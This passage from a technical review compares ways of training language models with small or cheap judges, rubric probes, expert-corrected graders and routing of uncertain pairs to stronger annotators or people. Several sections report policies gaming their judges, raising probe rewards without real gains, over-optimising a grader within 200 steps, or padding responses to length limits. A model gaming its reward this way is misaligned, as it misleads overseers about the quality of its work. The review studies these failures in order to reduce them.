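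The policy trained with the 1.7-billion probe also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 33.5% to 38.8%. These questions have definite answers, so the scores do not depend on GPT-4o's ratings. However, the gain is about ten questions, and Xie and colleagues do not report a result for the policy trained with the 8-billion judge.

The largest probe matched GPT-4o best on fixed responses, but the policy trained with it was the worst of the five. In a sample of eight groups of responses from late in training, it gave every response a reward close to 1, with a typical spread of 0.0005 within a group, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. Based on Razin and colleagues' result about reward models that score all responses alike, we would expect slow learning here. GRPO can add to the problem because it normally divides each reward's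 distance from the average by the spread, which magnifies tiny differences that may be noise.

The smaller probe shows a milder form of the problem. It gave an average reward of 0.91 in that sample, while GPT-4o gave the policy 0.64 on the test questions. The questions differ and the sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the policy had begun to raise its reward from the probe in ways that did not raise its score from GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues compared the policies only after 800 steps, so it is unclear whether quality would have fallen later, as it did with Kenton and colleagues' frozen judge.

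### Changing the judge but keeping the rubric

*QUBRIC*, a study from Amazon, trained comparable 32-billion-parameter policies with three judges that each checked one criterion at a time. It changed only the judge model.

| Judge | Difficult prompts | Creative writing | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
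| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The smallest judge had 32 billion parameters, the same as the policy, so the experiment did not test a judge smaller than the policy. The 235-billion-parameter judge was about seven times as large. The 32-billion judge needs less memory but not less computation per token, because the 235-billion model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one token.

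Judges seem to differ more when they score the whole rubric at once. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy separately with each of five judges, which gave single scores based on the same rubrics. The trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training, so the choice of judge accounted for about half of the largest gain. Three of the judges had at least 120 billion parameters, and the sizes of the other two are undisclosed. The rubrics did not prevent length bias. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share of responses reaching a limit of 4,000 characters rose from 4% to 97%. In a run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut that share from 43% to 0.2% without lowering the score.

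*ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a checklist with an overall score for long pieces of writing. The judge marked each checklist item as fully met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and all items counted equally. The table gives scores out of 100 on WritingBench, where a trained model grades the responses.

| Policy | Score before training | Judge | Trained on overall score | Trained on checklist |
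|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 44.6 | 4 billion | 59.6 | 71.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 44.6 | 8 billion | 61.3 | 75.7 |
| 4 billion | 72.4 | 4 billion | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| 4 billion | 72.4 | 8 billion | 79.7 | 82.6 |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, a 4-billion judge with a checklist beat an 8-billion judge without one by 10 points. No judge in the study was smaller than the policy it trained. The judge's size still mattered when it used a checklist. For the smaller policy, doubling the judge's size added 4.4 points with the checklist and 1.7 without it. For the larger policy, it added 0.8 points with the checklist and 1.5 without it.

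Part of the checklist's lead may come from a reward for length. Half of the reward in Chen and colleagues' method depends on how close the response comes to a target length, and they do not mention giving the other policies this reward. WritingBench also grades length. But with the 8-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's lead was nearly as large on style requirements (12 points) as on length requirements (13 points), so the length reward is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

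### Who makes the hard judgement

The main objection to these results is that the difficult part of the judgement has moved to writing the rubric. *QUBRIC* and *ACE-RL* both used the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for this. Xie and colleagues' science rubrics came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which was given reference answers. If a large model determines what a good answer must contain, a small judge that checks for it supplies only part of the annotation.

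*QUBRIC* defends this division of labour as good design. It distinguishes criteria that contain the knowledge needed to apply them from criteria that rely on the judge's own knowledge. To apply "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", the judge only has to find that explanation in the response, whereas "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands" requires the judge to know the science. Other judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 more often on criteria that contained the knowledge, where average chance-corrected agreement was 0.72, compared with 0.61 on criteria that did not. The 0.61 figure is uncertain because only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were of that kind.

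Using a large model to write the rubrics and a small one to do the checks also saves money, because there are far fewer rubrics than checks. Xie and colleagues trained for 800 steps with 8 prompts each and 4 responses per prompt, which produced 25,600 responses. At about 7.5 criteria per rubric, the judge made some 190,000 checks, while the 1,600 prompts needed only one rubric each. People could also read and correct that many rubrics, which they could not do for 190,000 verdicts.

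Gunjal and colleagues tested how much the writer matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on rubrics from different sources and measured its HealthBench score.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | 31.9% |
| Rubrics by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model | 32.7% |
| Rubrics by GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| Rubrics by o3-mini | 32.4% |
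| Rubrics by o3-mini with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics by people | 34.8% |

Even a rubric writer no larger than the policy provided most of the gain over using no rubric, which weakens the objection. *OpenRubrics* (2025) found something similar for accuracy. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, another small commercial model, applied them, accuracy averaged 71.3 across several benchmarks, compared with 64.9 for direct judging. The effect ranged from a 10-point loss on one benchmark to a 29-point gain on another.

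In Gunjal and colleagues' results, reference answers made more difference than the size of the model writing the rubric, adding 3.5 points for o3-mini. Writing a rubric still requires knowing what a good answer is, and a reference answer is one way to supply that knowledge. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that judges did worse with rubrics they had written themselves than with human-written ones, and that more computation when judging did not close the gap. This problem is most serious when the policy is more capable than every available annotator, because there may be no larger model to write the rubric and no reliable reference answer.

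### Agreement with GPT-4o and with people

A second objection is that a judge can agree with GPT-4o without agreeing with people. Xie and colleagues reply that they treated GPT-4o's verdicts as a practical target, not as the truth, because they wanted to replace an expensive judge with a cheaper one. They also ran two small checks in which members of the research team were the annotators.

In the first check, human verdicts matched GPT-4o's on 90.9% of 600 decisions, weighted by importance. Most disagreements concerned qualities such as completeness and clarity. The responses came from the dataset with six criteria per rubric. GPT-4o had written many of them to meet or fail those criteria, so they were probably easier to judge than a policy's ordinary responses. In the second check, an annotator compared the policy trained with the 1.7-billion probe with the untrained policy on 100 questions,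 without knowing which was which. The trained policy won 72 comparisons and lost 6, and the annotator called the rest ties or could not decide.

This is good evidence that training with the small probe produced a real improvement. But the annotator saw the reference answers and the criteria titles, so the check could not show whether the rubrics had left out something readers care about. No human compared the probe's policy with the one trained by the 8-billion-parameter judge, so the only evidence that the probe's policy was better comes from GPT-4o.

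*QUBRIC* checked 100 verdicts on single criteria against human judgment. The 235-billion-parameter judge agreed with people on 83, and in 16 of the other 17 it passed a response that people failed. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts and reasoning, which may have raised the agreement. The check did not include the 32-billion-parameter judge. Chen and colleagues had people compare finished responses, and they preferred those from the 4-billion-parameter policy trained on checklists to those from the one trained on overall scores.

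## Small annotators corrected by scarce expert or human feedback

Xie and colleagues fitted their probe to GPT-4o's verdicts once, then left it unchanged while the policy trained. A developer can instead have a cheap annotator do most of the labelling and keep paying a better one for occasional corrections. In principle, this prevents the policy from learning to exploit the annotator, as happened with Kenton and colleagues' judge, which was not updated during training.

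### Updating a grader with written comments

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on a task with no answer key. The policy read a short proposal for AI safety research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the policy and the annotator, so the two were the same size. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, stood in for the expert, and no human graded the plans.

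Opus first writes a report on the strengths and weaknesses of each plan in an initial batch, then scores the plan from 0 to 100. The researchers fine-tune the grader to reproduce both the report and the score. The grader alone then scores the policy's plans for 250 steps of reinforcement learning. By this point the policy writes differently, so Opus grades a fresh batch, the researchers fine-tune the grader again, and training continues. In the cheaper of two versions, Opus graded 3,000 plans at the start and 1,500 at each update.

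Ye and Benton measured the share of the performance gap recovered, with the policy before training as the baseline and a policy trained directly on Opus's scores as the ceiling. Reaching that ceiling took on the order of 100,000 graded plans and raised the average score by 18 points. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B writing short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.

| Source of the reward | Haiku 4.5, research plans | Qwen3-8B, stories |
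|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grader | 39% | 8% |
| Grader with a rubric based on expert comments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on expert comments | 100%, with 10 times fewer | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer |
| Expert's scores | 100% by definition | 100% by definition |

The uncorrected Haiku grader achieved about 7 of the 18 points, but only because Opus checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps and Ye and Benton kept the version from just before its scores fell. Adding the expert's advice to the grader's prompt did no better. Fine-tuning closed the rest of the gap, although they ran each method only once or twice.

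The expert's comments seem to matter more than the scores. When the researchers trained a Qwen grader to predict only the expert's score, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both. However, the score-only grader used a score head and did not reason before scoring, so the graders differed in form as well as in the feedback they were trained on.

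Updating the grader on fresh samples also mattered. Ye and Benton retrained the Qwen policy from the beginning with graders saved at different updates. The grader trained only on the original policy's stories did not recover the full gap, while graders from the second and third rounds did. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, and the difference appeared only after several hundred steps.

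A developer would like to know when a grader needs correcting. Let $A$ be a response's advantage, its score minus the average score for responses to the same prompt. Under simplifying assumptions, a training step changes the expert's average score by

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[ A_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{grader}} \right]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Training should therefore help as long as the two graders' advantages are positively correlated. In practice this estimate was too optimistic, and it usually predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. Measuring the correlation clearly also took about 1,000 expert samples, two thirds of a whole update in the cheaper version.

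Recovering 100% of the gap means that the policy learned to satisfy Opus, but the plans may not have become more useful to researchers. In *TASTE*, the newer Claude Opus 5 scored near chance at predicting which research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A Claude grader may also imitate another Claude model's comments more easily than a person's. The experiment is good evidence that a small number of comments can pass on an expert's standards, but someone still has to check those standards.

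### A small annotator and a large one

An earlier design divided the labelling between two reward models. In *TS-Align*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using a student annotator with about 370 million parameters and a teacher with 13 billion. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 30,000 prompts. The student scored all 16 and picked the best and worst, and the teacher decided which of those two was better. The policy then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO, and the student trained on the teacher's labels before the next round.

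After two rounds, the policy beat its starting version in 69.7% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The figure was 66.9% when only the student annotated and 72.1% when only the teacher did, so splitting the annotation between them recovered about 54% of the teacher's advantage over the student.

Zhang and colleagues report that the student handled 23 items a second and the teacher 15. If an item is one response, sharing the work cut labelling time by only about a quarter compared with using the teacher for everything. The design makes more sense with a much slower teacher.

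Correction also passed on the teacher's weaknesses, so it improved the student only where the teacher was the better annotator. The teacher had not been trained to recognise harmless answers and agreed with people on only 39% of one set of harmlessness pairs. Over the two rounds, the student's agreement with people fell from 57% to 49% on those pairs and rose from 57% to 65% on a set of helpfulness pairs.

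### Sending the doubtful pairs elsewhere

In TS-Align, the teacher checks one pair for every prompt, even when the choice is easy. Routing instead sends the better annotator only the pairs that the small one is likely to get wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a chain of judges that starts with a weak model and moves to a stronger one whenever the current judge's confidence is too low.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used routing during training, sending pairs that their reward model was uncertain about to the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The reward model and the policy each had 8 billion parameters. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A pair may be a close call, in which case a better judge adds little, or it may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Their method measures the second kind and routes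 pairs only on that basis.

On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, sending uncertain pairs (44% of the total) to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 77.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 88.1%. Routing had a much smaller effect on the policy. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% without routing, 29.8% when uncertain pairs (18% of the total) went to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.5% when a similar share was chosen at random.

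Routing can also send pairs to people. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) predicts which pairs would benefit most from a human label. *RLTHF* looks for labels that are probably wrong. GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini labels every pair, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the method then subtracts the reward model's score for the response labeled worse from its score for the one labeled better. A strongly negative difference means that the label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data, so the method reverses it without human review. People label the next most doubtful pairs. The reward model then trains again on the human labels, which are duplicated to give them more weight, and on the model labels that its scores most clearly support.

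The table gives the resulting policies' win rates against the model they started from, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The policies had 3 billion parameters, so this was not a test of an annotator smaller than the policy.

| Labels | HH-RLHF, GPT-4o | Reddit summaries, GPT-4o | Reddit summaries, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| Human labels on a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
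| Human labels on a targeted 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

Targeting worked much better than choosing pairs at random, and it removed the disadvantage of starting with the weaker annotator. But the researchers had altered the human labels before the experiment. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. They argue that the reversed labels were mostly mistakes, and policies trained on the corrected set did score higher. But this step also removed many of the human choices that are hardest for a reward model to predict, which makes the remaining ones easier to recover from a small sample. After targeted labelling, the reward models matched the adjusted labels on 88–90% of test pairs, well above the 72–77% at which trained raters usually agree. A real team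 would get noisier answers from its raters and would probably need more than 6–7%.

The possible savings are clearer in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which used routing only for evaluation. It paired GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without writing text and costs 277 times less. On 1,610 pairs, JEV sent 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. Routing saved less on two harder sets, where JEV was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. There, JEV had to send on 74% of pairs to match GPT-6, which saved only a quarter of the cost.

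### Errors made with confidence

Routing depends on the small annotator being less certain when it is wrong, but a systematic bias can make it confidently wrong. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse response has the more appealing style, and Xu and colleagues' reward model chose correctly only 44.9% of the time, which is below chance. Routing 44% of all pairs raised accuracy on this part to 65.3%, still far below DeepSeek-R1's 78.9%. Evidently, the reward model was too confident in many of its errors for those pairs to be routed. Li and colleagues also found that JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. On free prose with no reference answer, every language model they tested was close to chance yet confident.

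Asking a model how sure it is can work even worse. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model predict 100 rolls of a weighted three-sided die from a description. The model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the weighting, and 15 when the description let it predict the results almost perfectly.

Lail also separates a judge's ignorance from real disagreement among people. On sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people, choosing items for human labelling by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, because another human label adds little when people are evenly split, as with the two road-trip summaries. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well. Ye and Benton found no benefit from asking the expert about the plans or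 stories on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, although they tested this only for feedback placed in the grader's prompt.

A stronger model may not catch the confident errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three stronger models judged 83 criteria that JEV had confidently judged wrongly. The median of their verdicts matched JEV's wrong answer in 82 cases.

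Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

The correlation was higher still among the most accurate judges, including ones from different companies.

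People are more likely to make different mistakes from the annotator's if they judge independently. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that dividing fact-checks between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. But people relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. A developer who wants human corrections should therefore probably hide the annotator's label.

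### Checking a random sample

Human labels on randomly chosen pairs can reveal errors that an annotator makes confidently. Suppose an annotator confidently picks the worse response in one pair out of twenty, always for the same reason. If people labeled only the pairs it was unsure about, they would see none of these errors. A random sample of 400 pairs would include about 20 of them, probably enough for someone to notice the pattern, and labeling the sample would cost $400 to $4,000 at the prices Lambert gives.

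How the human labels are used also matters. Lee and colleagues gained nothing from mixing human and AI labels, and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that mixing does not generally correct a bias. Suppose the annotator always prefers the longer of two responses on some kind of question, while people prefer it only 20% of the time. If 10% of the labels are human, the mixed labels still favor the longer response 92% of the time, and the policy learns to write long responses.

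Xia and colleagues instead have both the annotator and people label a small sample, then use the difference to correct the loss on the full dataset:

$$L = L_{\text{AI}}(\text{all pairs}) - \left[\, L_{\text{AI}}(\text{sample}) - L_{\text{human}}(\text{sample}) \,\right]$$

In the example, the annotator's rate of 100% is 80 points above the human rate, and subtracting that difference gives the correct 20%. The method works even if no one knows in advance which labels are wrong, but the sample has to resemble the rest of the data or be reweighted to match it.

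In one test, Xia and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter policy to continue film reviews positively. They reversed 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs. The policy beat its starting version 83.9% of the time with ordinary mixing, 93.3% with the correction and 96.1% with entirely correct labels. Ordinary training already tolerates random errors best, so the test does not show how well the method removes a consistent bias. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the labels that counted as human.

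Choosing pairs by a rule instead of at random can create a bias. An annotator might overrate long answers to factual questions and underrate long answers to personal ones, so that the errors cancel across a whole dataset. If the rule picks mostly factual questions, the errors no longer cancel. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this mathematically in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* and propose choosing pairs that help separate human preferences from the judge's bias. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, their rule reduced the estimated loss in policy quality by 29.1% compared with a similar rule that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. Their rule needs some pairs that both people and the judge have already labelled, so a developer still has to pay for some human labels before selection begins.
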